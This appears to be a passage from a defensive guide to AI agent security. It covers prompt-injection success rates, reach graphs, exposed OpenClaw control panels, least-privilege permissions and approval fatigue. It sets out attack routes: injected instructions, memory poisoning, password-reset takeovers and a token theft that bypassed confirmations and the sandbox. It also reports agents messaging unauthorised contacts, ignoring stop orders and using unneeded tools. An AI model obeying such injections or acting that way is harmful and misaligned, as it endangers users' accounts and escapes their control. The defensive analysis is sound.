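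The improvement over Opus 4.8 is large, but the tests differ in difficulty. In the coding test, Gray Swan's attack program had trained on earlier models and did not adapt to Opus 5. In the browser test, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, which is a good result but is statistically compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios. Anthropic was still preparing a public bug bounty that would let outsiders attack the model.

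An agent may also resist attacks in one setting but not in another. Without added safeguards, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of attempts in coding tasks but 29.7% in browser tasks. Someone choosing an agent to read email and web pages should therefore ask for results on those tasks.

Comparing different companies' models is harder. Anthropic tested several models against 1,130 attacks that Gray Swan had collected earlier in the year. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But the attacks were fixed, so the criticism by Nasr and colleagues applies here too, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

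OpenAI's figures come from a different test. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat, but on 3.77% of those hidden in content an agent processed. The higher figure is the relevant one for an assistant that reads email from strangers. VentureBeat found that, as of June, Google had published no prompt-injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

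### Why a low rate per attempt can still fail

The earlier formula for a program with many components also applies to repeated attempts. An attacker can send 100 emails at almost no cost. If each has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

A model that resists one wording often resists similar ones, so real attempts are not independent. Published results for earlier Claude models show how far the formula overshoots. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat and are for the model operating a computer's screen without safeguards.

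| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The measured values are lower but still many times the rate for one attempt. The gap arises partly because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. When Opus 5 operated a screen without safeguards, about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario. The success rate was about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13. A buyer learns more from the number of scenarios where an attack succeeded than from the average over all attempts.

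Anthropic points out that real attackers don't know the target's exact set-up, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, since they may reveal an attacker who is still practising. But anyone can buy a consumer agent, practise on their own copy and send only the attack that works.

An attacker can also target many people once instead of one person many times, so that each victim receives only one suspicious email. If the email succeeds against 0.2% of assistants and reaches 100,000 of them, it hijacks 200 on average, whether or not the attempts are independent.

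### Better models or less access?

Model developers emphasise how quickly their models are improving. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny calling Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet". The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, makes a stronger claim, but the zero attack success rate in the browser test applies only with the added safeguards. Anthropic reported that these safeguards cut the success rate from 8.0% to 1.4% in a browser test of the earlier Opus 4.5.

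David C argues that developers should expect some injections to succeed and use ordinary software, whose rules a model can't override, to limit what the agent can do when they do. He supports measures that make attacks harder, but warns against lists of forbidden phrases, which an attacker can always avoid by rewording, and against any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. He writes that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

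OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, considers prevention impossible in general but thinks developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. There is still disagreement about whether a low enough attack success rate can justify giving an agent broad access.

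A low attack success rate in tests is probably acceptable for a dinner booking, because the worst result is a lost deposit. It is much harder to justify for a mailbox that receives password-reset links. The measured rate covers only the attacks somebody tried on one version of a model, and a new technique could quickly raise it. The damage a successful attack could do depends on the agent's permissions, which the user can check in advance. David C advises assuming the worst that an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools could do. The dinner assistant's tools would let a stranger read and delete its user's mail, write to her friends in her name and spend up to her card's limit.

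## Tracing how far a break-in would spread

An attacker who can read the user's mail may also get into accounts the assistant has no permission to use, because many websites reset passwords by emailing a link. A list of the assistant's permissions doesn't show these accounts. To find them, a reviewer has to ask what each piece of access would let an attacker open next.

### How to draw a reach graph

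A reach graph has a point for each component, credential and data store. An arrow runs from one point to another if control of the first gives access to the second. A component's blast radius is everything an attacker who controls it can reach by following the arrows.

Security engineers have long drawn similar graphs of computer networks. *Thinking in Graphs* (2026) credits Phillips and Swiler with introducing the attack graph, in which each arrow is an action that takes the attacker from one state of the network to another. A reach graph leaves out the individual actions, so one person can draw one agent's graph on a sheet of paper.

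1. Draw a point for every component in the inventory and every row of the access table.
2. Give each password, key or token its own point, separate from the account it opens, because an attacker can copy it and use it from another computer.
3. From each component, draw an arrow to everything its process can open, even if the component never needs it. In an ordinary desktop program, every library gets the same arrows.
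4. At each new point, ask what someone who held it could open next, and add those arrows.
5. Write any condition beside the arrow, such as "only if the bank skips its second login check".
6. Pick a component, mark every point its arrows lead to, and continue from the marked points until there are no new ones. The marked points are its blast radius.

Developers can find some of the arrows automatically. *PRISM* (2026), which describes a method for removing tools that agents don't need, uses two rules. One links one tool to another if the first returns the type of data the second requires, as when a contact search returns an address and the mail tool needs one. The other searches recorded runs for text that repeatedly appears in one tool's output and then in another's input, which can reveal a token being passed between them. But this second rule finds only links that occur in the recorded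 runs, so it would miss a password reset if none of the runs included one.

Dehghantanha draws defences, such as content filters, as blocked arrows, which helps a reviewer see which link most needs protection. But attackers who adapt get past most filters, so it is safer to treat an arrow in a reach graph as blocked only if software outside the attacker's control enforces the block.

### How the blast radius differs from the attack surface

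The computer scientists Manadhata and Wing developed a formal measure of a system's attack surface. They count the resources an attacker can use to send data into the system or get data out, and sort them into methods (functions the program offers), channels (such as network connections) and data items (such as files). Each resource contributes its damage potential divided by the effort an attacker needs to use it. The attack surface is expressed as three totals, one for each kind of resource.

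A method that runs with root privileges has a higher damage potential than one without them, so the measure partly accounts for what happens after a break-in. Suppose a function that opens email attachments runs with the user's full permissions, and anyone can send it a file. If it scores 4 for damage and 1 for effort, it contributes 4 to the total. If the developer moves it to a restricted account that scores 1 for damage, it contributes 1.

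However, the measure covers only the privileges of the entry point. If the user makes her mailbox the recovery address for ten more websites, the blast radius of anything that can read her mail grows by ten accounts, but the score stays the same because the assistant's methods, channels and files haven't changed.

### A worked example of expected loss

Suppose the dinner assistant has five components. Four are parsers, which read mail, web pages, PDFs and images, and the fifth holds the user's tokens and acts on her accounts. An attacker has a 1% chance of taking over each one in a year. All her data together is worth 100 units. The expected loss per year is then roughly

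p₁V₁ + p₂V₂ + … + p₅V₅,

where p is the chance that an attacker takes over a component and V is the value of everything in its blast radius.

In the first design below, all five components share one process. In the other two, the developer has isolated the parsers and turned the fifth component into a broker, a small trusted program that holds the access and carries out only requests that its rules allow.

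| Design | Calculation | Expected yearly loss | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared process reaches all the data | 5 × 1% × 100 | About 5 units | About 4.9% |
| Each parser reaches 5 units and the broker reaches 100 | (4 × 1% × 5) + (1% × 100) | About 1.2 units | About 1% |
| The same, but the mail parser can use password-reset messages to reach everything | (3 × 1% × 5) + (2 × 1% × 100) | About 2.15 units | About 2% |

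Splitting the program reduces the loss by 3.8 units, but the single reset arrow adds back a quarter of that. If the reset chain works only half the time because some sites ask for a second login check, the loss is about 1.7 units.

The calculation also helps a developer decide what to work on next. In the second design, the broker accounts for 1 of the 1.2 units. Halving the chance that the broker is taken over would remove 0.5 units, while making all four parsers perfectly secure would remove only 0.2.

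These sums assume that takeovers are rare enough that years with two of them hardly matter. The exact figure for the shared process is 4.9 units, because an attacker can't take the same data twice. For the same reason, a data store counts once in a blast radius even if several arrows lead to it. The sums also assume that the components fail independently. If all five relied on one library, and a flaw in it always let the attacker take over all five together, every design would have a 1% chance of losing 100 units, so the split would achieve nothing.

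The values are invented, and in practice somebody has to choose them. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a scheme for agents that delegate work to other agents, in which each resource gets a number from 0 to 1 for the damage its loss would add. Each agent has a damage budget that shrinks before every action, and it can reach only resources that fit within what remains. The paper proves that an agent can never pass on a larger blast radius than its own, but the proof holds for whatever numbers the operator chose. An operator who scores a mailbox only for the correspondence in it, forgetting that it can be used to reset a bank password, could still lose the bank account to an agent that stayed within its budget.

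For personal data, a rough ranking is probably enough, and it could be based on how hard each loss would be to repair. A leak of a friend's messages would then rank above a stolen card number, because a bank can replace the card in a few days but nobody can make the messages private again.

### Links that people miss

An attacker who can read a user's mail through her assistant can use password resets to take over her other accounts. At a shop, for example, the attacker enters her address on the login page, asks for a new password, reads the link from her mailbox and locks her out. If the assistant can also delete mail, the attacker can remove the shop's warning before she sees it. She can check which accounts are exposed by starting a reset on each important one and noting what the site asks for besides the emailed link. One mailbox may also be the recovery address for another, so the attacker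 could go on to reset the accounts tied to the second mailbox.

Configuration files are another common link. An agent that works for weeks without a new login has to store its tokens, often in an ordinary file. OpenClaw, the open-source agent that the Cline attacker installed, also frequently keeps its working notes in unencrypted text files or small databases. According to *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026), those notes can contain raw keys. Every component that can read the user's home folder therefore needs an arrow to those files, and the files need arrows to each account the keys open.

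Many people use their Google or Apple account to sign in to other sites, so an attacker with access to a browser session still logged in to that account may be able to enter those sites too, even where the user is currently logged out. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* lists browser history and cookies among the things OpenClaw needs to work as designed.

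A map of how a break-in could spread needs arrows both to and from the agent's memory. An attacker who reads the memory learns what the agent has handled, and one who writes to it may control what the agent does later. MITRE (2026), a non-profit research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems, found that OpenClaw stored web pages, the user's commands and plug-in output in the same way, with no trust levels or expiry dates. A component that can only save a note may therefore have an indirect route to every tool. MITRE also describes a demonstration by the security firm HiddenLayer, in which a malicious web page planted instructions that persisted in OpenClaw's future prompts. The attacker could then send the agent new commands from a remote server.

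Devices that share data need arrows between them. An attacker who breaks into a user's laptop can take phone photos from a synced folder, and any file he adds to that folder will be copied to the user's other computers. Some agents may also control a second device directly. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, quotes a post on Moltbook, a social network for agents, in which an agent claimed it could wake its user's phone, open any app, tap and type. The post is weak evidence that the agent had this control, but Android's accessibility services make most of those actions possible.

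Finally, the graph needs points for other people. The user's mailbox contains their emails, shared folders contain their files, and they are likely to trust a message from her account. She can't trace the arrows past these people, since she doesn't know what they would open or reveal if an attacker wrote to them in her name.

Agents sometimes use accounts that their users don't remember connecting. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) examined reports of security problems with OpenClaw. One user said he had connected it to Discord and Telegram, and it then sent messages on Discord and Instagram without his permission. Access control failures were the largest category, at 35.3% of the weaknesses in the study. That is a share of reported problems, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

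### What an exposed OpenClaw panel opened

OpenClaw has a control panel, a web page where the owner chats with the agent and changes its settings. By default, only a browser on the same computer can open it. In January 2026, when the agent was still called Clawdbot, many owners put the panel on the public internet so they could use it from anywhere.

In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Cruz describes two ways owners opened the panel to outside connections. Some put the panel behind a proxy, a program that forwards connections from outside. The panel checked the proxy's address instead of the visitor's, so it treated a stranger as the owner sitting at the same computer. The developers later fixed the check, according to Pillar Security's *Caught in the Wild*. Other owners changed a setting so that the panel accepted outside connections with only a password or token, which could be as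 short as the letter "a".

Jamieson O'Reilly, the founder of the security firm Dvuln, searched for these panels with Shodan, a search engine for devices on the internet, and found hundreds. In a news report quoted in *Deploying Moltbot (Formerly Clawdbot)* (2026), he said that eight of those he had examined by hand had no login check, while the rest had some protection.

The open panels showed the agent's configuration file, including its credentials in plain text. PromptRiskDB's *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution* lists four kinds of credentials found across several panels.

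| Credential | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Anthropic API key | Using Claude models at the owner's expense |
| Telegram bot token | Reading messages sent to the owner's bot and replying as the bot |
| Slack login token | Reading and posting whatever its scopes allow, possibly in an employer's workspace |
| Signal device-linking address | Pairing a device with a Signal account so that it can read and send messages |

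According to PromptRiskDB, O'Reilly could have used such tokens to copy whole conversation histories and send messages as the owner. A Telegram bot token would not normally allow this on its own, because a bot sees only the chats it takes part in. But the panel also kept its own history, and O'Reilly said an intruder could download months of private messages and attachments from every connected service, according to Krebs on Security.

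He also sent the agent commands through the panel's chat. The agent printed the file containing its standing instructions, and MITRE reports that he gained root access inside the container, the sandbox where the agent ran.

A reach graph drawn from the configuration file alone would have shown most of this in advance, but the effect on the owner would have been easier to overlook. O'Reilly pointed out that an intruder who controls the agent can also hide messages from her or change the agent's replies before she reads them. An owner who relies on her agent to tell her about security warnings should therefore draw an arrow from the agent to those warnings and have them sent somewhere else as well.

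Keeping the panel off the internet did not remove the risk. On 1 February, a researcher disclosed a flaw that an attacker could exploit by getting a user to click a single malicious link. The user's browser then connected to the attacker's server and sent it the panel's token. With that token, the attacker could switch off OpenClaw's requests for confirmation, leave the sandbox and run commands on the computer itself. A careless graph would have shown both defences as blocked arrows, even though anyone who controlled the panel could bypass them.

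Laboratory tests suggest that attackers can often follow these arrows. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) tried 205 attacks on QClaw, a variant of OpenClaw, and 113 succeeded. Twelve of the 14 attempts to obtain credentials worked, as did two-thirds of the attempts to move on to other systems. These rates depend on which attacks the researchers chose, so they don't predict how often a real intruder would succeed.

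### How many panels were exposed?

The published counts differ widely because researchers counted different things. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* searched for the titles of the panel's web page under its first two names. Cruz, of the security-rating firm Bitsight, scanned the default port every day. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* describes another firm's continuous scan, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives the scan's exact figures. A later count appears in a VentureBeat article that Claw Times reposted.

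| Source | Date in 2026 | Count | How the researchers got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 | Search for two page titles |
| Cruz | 27 January to 8 February | More than 30,000 | All the different panels seen in daily scans |
| SecurityScorecard | Early February | 40,214 | Continuous scan, covering 28,663 internet addresses |
| Claw Times | Late March | Almost 500,000 | One Censys search during an interview |

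The last figure, 500,000, is hard to reconcile with another account of Censys data. The site longform.social reports that Censys's March figure was of the same order of magnitude as SecurityScorecard's from February, which suggests tens of thousands of panels. Different search terms may explain the gap. The paper *ASTELD* (2026) repeats the larger figure and describes about 15,000 of the 500,000 as directly open to a known attack.

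Censys noted that most of the panels it saw still required a token, so a visible panel is not necessarily open. Estimates of the share with a vulnerability vary. SecurityScorecard gave a figure of 35.4% in its own article, while Infosecurity Magazine reported 63% from the same firm's research.

None of the counts measures how far a break-in would spread. Many owners ran OpenClaw on rented servers, which Cruz says cost as little as $5. A test server with no accounts connected exposes very little, but Cruz also traced some panels to organisations in healthcare, finance and government. He quotes researchers who set up a decoy panel and recorded the first probes within minutes. The more capable attackers ignored the language model and tried to run commands through the panel's programming interface.

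### When an agent can reach more than its user

The dinner assistant can reach at most what its user can reach, but a company's agent may be able to reach more than the employee using it. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes an agent that helps developers across an organisation and runs with the organisation's credentials. An employee without permission to open a project can ask the agent to fetch that project's source code, and the agent's credentials will let it do so.

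In a reach graph, every employee's account then has an arrow to the agent, and through it to everything the agent can open. Suppose ten employees can each open 5 units of the company's data, with no overlap, and an attacker has a 1% chance a year of taking over each account. The expected loss is 0.5 units a year. If all ten can use an agent that reaches 100 units, it rises to about 9.6. Nobody's official permissions have changed, so someone reviewing the employees' accounts would not find the problem. Goel proposes giving the agent a token that carries only the permissions of the person asking.

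Agents can also gain access by starting other programs. Goel's second example is an agent in a sandbox that can trigger a company's automated release system. The release system has passwords for the live product, so the agent can affect that product even though its sandbox doesn't contain them. If an agent has permission to start a program, the diagram therefore needs an arrow to whatever that program can reach.

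Attackers who are already inside a company's network could follow the same arrows. Researchers at Orca Security, quoted by Krebs on Security, warn that an intruder can put instructions in overlooked fields that an agent will read, and so use the agent's access instead of breaking into each system separately. Jeremy Turner of SecurityScorecard advises companies to treat each agent as a separate identity with its own permissions, much like a new employee.

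### What the graph cannot show

An arrow shows that an attacker could take a step, but not how likely that step is. For consumer agents, these likelihoods are mostly guesses. MITRE used the maturity of each attack technique as a substitute, separating techniques that researchers had demonstrated from those that attackers had already used. This helps set priorities, but it doesn't provide a yearly likelihood like the 1% used in the worked example.

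Comparisons between designs are more reliable than the totals. If every component's chance of takeover is 0.1% instead of 1%, all three expected losses fall to about a tenth, and their order stays the same. The order depends more on the broker's risk relative to the other components. With the parsers at 1%, splitting the program lowers the expected loss unless the broker's chance of takeover rises to about 4.8%. A developer can therefore justify the split without knowing the exact figures, provided the broker isn't much easier to attack than the parts it replaced.

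The graph also doesn't show how long the access behind each arrow lasts. The security firm Penligent quotes Microsoft's advice to treat OpenClaw as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials". An attacker can keep using a stolen credential that never expires for months after a break-in, while a shorter-lived token stops working within hours.

An agent's ability to combine tools is harder to represent. *X-AgentRed* (2026) builds a graph by checking whether one tool's effect can supply what another needs to run. It cautions that a path between tools doesn't show whether using them is safe, because the same steps can lead to different results depending on the information and permissions involved. For example, an assistant that reads a message and emails its contents follows the same path whether the recipient is a friend or an attacker.

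Agents also use tools their tasks don't require. Goel gave an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 five tools, including two for reading and writing files and one for running any command. In a task that needed only the file tools, it used the command tool in 4 of 10 runs, with no attacker involved. In all 10 runs of another test, it ran a script that sent secrets out. Ten runs of a small experimental agent can't establish a rate, and the first result is compatible with a true rate of about 12% to 74%. But they do show that a graph of the tools a task should need can leave out tools the agent will use.

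A tool that runs commands needs an arrow to every file, program and network service that the agent's account can use. On an ordinary laptop, the graph soon includes nearly everything the user has, and more detail adds little until someone removes some of the agent's access.

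## Cutting permissions and approvals to what a task needs

Suppose the dinner assistant's user tells it, "Find the invoice and pay it." She means a $180 bill from the plumber who repaired her sink. The task requires one email, one attachment and one payment, but the assistant would carry it out with all the access listed in the access table.

### Reducing access step by step

She can begin by removing access that no current task uses. In the table, that means switching off the accessibility service on her phone and deleting the exported password list. Unused access tends to come back. In its advice on agent identities, Microsoft describes teams that give an agent a read-only role, later want it to fix the problems it finds, and then grant it far more access than the repairs require.

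Read permission is safer than write permission. An attacker who can only read her mailbox can't write to her friends in her name or delete a warning from her bank. But he could still use password-reset links, so a read-only token leaves one of the most dangerous arrows in the reach graph. Microsoft recommends separate roles for gathering information and for making changes. Using only the first role, the assistant could look for the invoice but couldn't send mail or pay anyone.

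She can limit the remaining access by folder, account, recipient and amount. For example, she might let the assistant pay only people already saved as payees at her bank, from an account that holds little money, and no more than $200 at a time. She also needs a daily limit, because 50 payments of $200 come to $10,000.

Such limits are useless if an attacker can set them. In a common fraud, a criminal sends a convincing invoice with his own bank details. If the assistant's software took the payee and the maximum payment from that invoice, the payment would pass every check. The software should take the payee from the bank's saved list and the maximum from the user.

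An agent that logs in as its user leaves records that look like the user's own. Microsoft recommends giving each agent its own identity, with a named owner and a stated purpose. It warns that agents sharing one credential are hard to hold to account and slow to cut off. Many consumer services offer no separate login for an agent, but a user can get part of the benefit by giving the agent a payment card that only it uses, or by forwarding bills to a separate email address.

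An assistant can have a permanent identity but only temporary permissions. Suppose it makes three payments a day, each with a token that lasts 15 minutes. A working token then exists for 45 minutes a day, so a thief who copies the assistant's files at a random moment has about a 3% chance of getting one. But an attacker who controls the assistant can wait for the next payment. The program that issues the tokens should run outside the assistant, so that this attacker can't issue more.

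A useful log entry records which agent acted, which permission it used, what it opened or changed, for whom, and when. Microsoft adds an ID that connects the original request to every later step, and considers a log useless for an investigation if it contains only the model's replies. The agent should not be able to edit the log.

Once the bank confirms the payment, the task's permissions should end. But *AC4A* (2026), which describes a permission system for agents, warns that deleting one permission may not end the agent's access, because another permission can cover the same data.

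For the invoice, the changes look like this.

| Part of the task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the invoice | Read, send and delete any mail | Search and read mail for 15 minutes |
| Opening the attachment | Nearly every file on the Mac | One attachment in one folder |
| Paying the plumber | Whatever the bank's website allows while she is logged in | One payment of up to $200 to a saved payee |
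| Identity | The user's own | The assistant's own, marked as acting for her |
| Record | The assistant's notes | A log that the assistant cannot change |
| After the payment | All access continues | Both permissions expire |

After these changes, an attacker who steers the assistant could still make it overpay the plumber by $20 or read unrelated mail for 15 minutes, but could not make it empty her account, delete her files or write to her friends.

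### What current agents enforce

Few products offer all these controls. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) treated the language model as an untrusted user of a computer and examined whether the software around it would still enforce the rules. The paper tested four open-source agents in their recommended default settings, assuming an attacker who could either send the agent messages or get a malicious skill installed.

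The researchers ran each agent in a virtual machine and restored it to a clean state before every attack. They monitored the operating system to see whether the attack had worked, so they didn't have to trust the agent's replies. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries.

| Agent | Main aim of the design | Attacks that applied | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
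| OpenClaw | Many features | 16 | 16 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a restricted environment | 16 | 11 |
| IronClaw | Security | 12 | 7 |
| Nanobot | A small amount of code | 15 | 7 |

Pirch and colleagues credit IronClaw's result to its focus on security and its smaller set of features. But Nanobot, which aims only to be small, had as many failures as IronClaw even though more of the attacks applied to it. The researchers chose the attacks to probe particular defences, so the counts don't measure how likely a real break-in is.

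All four agents sent messages to people they hadn't been told to contact. A limit on recipients would have prevented this, but none enforced one. Each agent also let one user get another's data, which matters less for an assistant with a single user. IronClaw had only four broad permissions for its tools, and the paper describes finer control as uncommon. An attacker could alter the logs of every agent except Nanobot.

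Permission settings in commercial products have different gaps. In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner tested the settings of five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI for *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026). They found no way to set permissions for ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, and it opened Gmail without asking. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, although they had chosen "Needs approval". In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, they could revoke an old session's access to a folder only through the operating system or by uninstalling the app. They could see only the products' behaviour, and the companies may have changed it since.

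### Fixed, derived and learned permissions

Someone or something has to decide what each task needs. A developer can declare fixed permissions in advance, or software can derive them from the user's request or learn them from what the agent normally does.

| Approach | What it would allow for the invoice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | Reading mail and paying saved payees at any time | The permissions have to cover every task the agent might get |
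| Derived from the request | A mail search now, and one payment after the search | The software may misread the request |
| Learned from past behaviour | A payment that resembles earlier ones | It may block the first payment to a new plumber |

Fixed permissions suit components with one job. A weather skill never needs the user's mail, as Pirch and colleagues point out, so its developer can permanently block that access. A fixed list for the whole assistant soon becomes almost as long as the access table.

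Deriving permissions from each task can keep the list short. In *AC4A*, a user can write that the agent may see her calendar for July, and a language model turns the sentence into a formal permission that she can check and edit. The system can also infer permissions from a request or a plan. The request "Find the invoice and pay it" doesn't include a payee or an amount, so the software can grant only the search at first. Those details come from an email that a stranger may have written, so the payment permission needs a separate check against the bank's list of payees.

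Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems for setting permissions user by user. They checked whether each system required little work from the user, defined its rules formally, and enforced them the same way every time. No system fully met all three criteria. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) learns permissions by recording an agent during a trial period, assumed to be free of attacks, and then deriving three kinds of rule.

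1. It notes which tool may follow which. If the agent always lists the files in a folder before it reads one, the software later blocks a run that skips the listing.
2. It groups similar inputs and writes a text pattern for each group, so that a rule can accept file names or email addresses it has never encountered.
3. It sets ranges for measurements such as the length of the input, the running time and the hour of day.

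The researchers tested the system on a research assistant and an IT support agent, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For each agent, they derived the rules from 60 normal requests and tested them on 40 more normal requests and 10 bad ones. The rules stopped 18 of the 20 bad requests and wrongly blocked 8 of the 80 normal ones. Another six normal requests failed because the model made something up, such as a file that did not exist.

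The test included only 20 bad requests, so 18 successes are compatible with a true rate of roughly 68% to 99%. Some of the bad requests were also easy to recognise. The published examples for the research assistant include an email address with two @ signs and a request for research from 2028. An attacker trying to steal the plumber's payment would supply a valid account number, which would be harder to recognise as bad.

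The learned rules can allow more than they appear to. One published rule is supposed to let the research assistant read only text files in two folders. But as printed, the last part of its pattern accepts any text file whose path contains no spaces, so the assistant could also read a file of passwords in another folder. Rules learned from only 10 requests were so general that they accepted practically any input.

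Abaev and colleagues acknowledge that rare but valid requests may fall outside the rules, and that text patterns can't reliably separate harmless free text from an attack. A first payment to a new plumber and a payment to a criminal would both be unusual for the assistant. Learned rules can flag both for a closer check, but somebody still has to decide which one is legitimate.

A system that treats a user's approvals as preferences would also learn to allow actions the user approved without reading the prompt. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, participants described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time.

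### How often people approve

Many agents prompt the user for approval before they act. Approval fatigue sets in when prompts come so often that people approve them without reading. Several studies from 2026 measured approval rates.

Most of the figures on how often users approve permission prompts come from Anthropic, which sells an alternative to those prompts. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of them, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the rate at 97%. These rates alone don't prove that users were careless, because most of the commands were probably safe.

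In a controlled test, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research company, to work with the agent in a practice environment. During each session, the company replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with fatigue. The testers had no files of their own at risk, so people at work might be more careful.

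*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people outside the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The first group had to allow or deny every action. In the second, a model approved routine actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

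| Study and group | What people had to judge | Share they approved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Code users | All permission prompts | 97% |
| Anthropic, paid testers | One dangerous command | 86.4% |
| Yan, every action | Actions beyond the request | 40.3% |
| Yan, model first | Actions beyond the request | 46.1% |
| Yan, own rules | Actions beyond the request | 66.8% |

The people who wrote their own rules did worst, mainly because they rarely used the rules to decide anything. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved most of the assistant's requests. The 66.8% covers only actions that reached a prompt, so it excludes those people had already ruled out. When all their out-of-scope actions are counted, 60.4% still went ahead, compared with 40.3% for the people who decided on each action separately.

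Some of those approvals were probably sensible, such as letting the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed. Excluding the phone call, the approval rates fall to 32%, 40% and 61%. Yan also assigned some later recruits directly to the rule-writing group, so the comparison wasn't fully random. The study still shows that a good prompt is not enough, because every prompt described the action in plain language and showed the data, recipient or amount.

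Anthropic now offers an auto mode in which a second model, instead of the user, reviews most of Claude's actions. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers had to judge. In October 2026 the company announced that it would make auto mode the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its main consumer and team plans. But an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic says auto mode does not replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

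Michael and Roesner object that users often can't see or control what a model reviewer allows. A model may well be more reliable than a tired person, but it can also miss an attack, so the $200 limit should apply whether a person or a model approves the payment.

### Which actions need a prompt

Frequent prompts also lead people to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and 31 involved a prompt that didn't explain what the command would do. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains.

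*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a way to ask for the user's approval only when an action matters. The software refuses some actions, allows low-risk ones and asks about the rest, depending on how much harm an action could do and whether the user can undo it. For the dinner assistant, the division might look like this:

| Decision | Actions |
|---|---|
| Allow | Search restaurant sites, read one calendar, save a file in its own folder |
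| Ask | Pay a bill, send private information to a new recipient, delete something permanently, install a program |
| Refuse | Change a password or recovery address, raise its own spending limit, switch off the log |

This can keep the number of prompts low. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), agents completed 97 ordinary tasks with an average of 0.75 prompts per task, although the approvers were simulated. At that rate, a person who gave an assistant 20 such tasks a day would still see about 15 prompts. The paper also warns that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter.

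Software outside the model has to enforce the approval prompt. Yan cites a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without asking her and did not stop when she told it to.

Many existing prompts contain too little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some products ask only "Allow this action?", and most show a raw command on one line. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a plain description of the action, a sign of whether the user can undo it, the agent's reason, an option to change the details, and a clear statement of what happens if nobody answers. For the invoice, the prompt could read:

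> Pay $180.00 to Harbor Plumbing, a payee you saved in March, from your household account? You may not be able to get this money back. The bill came by email on Tuesday. If you do not answer, the assistant will not pay.

The software should write this text from the payment order that the bank will receive. If the model wrote it, an attacker who had steered the model could describe a theft as a plumbing bill. The approval should also expire if the payee or the amount changes. *Approve What, Exactly?* says that approval protects only the effects described in the prompt. If the same step also emailed her bank statement to somebody, her consent to the payment would not cover the email.

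People may pay more attention to a whole plan than to each command. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. But many probably reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they notice danger.

### Does narrow access defeat a general assistant?

The main objection to least privilege is that nobody can know a general assistant's tasks in advance. A short list of permissions would block useful requests, and a list long enough to avoid this would give the assistant access to nearly all the user's data.

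There is some evidence that people want assistants with wide reach. In *From Fragmentation to Integration*, Xu and Li (2026) showed 116 people in the United States storyboards of agents that would manage their privacy across several apps. The three most popular ideas all dealt with information people had already shared, and each gave the agent partial or full autonomy. One would delete a user's input history at regular intervals. Participants often trusted an AI to do this more accurately than they could.

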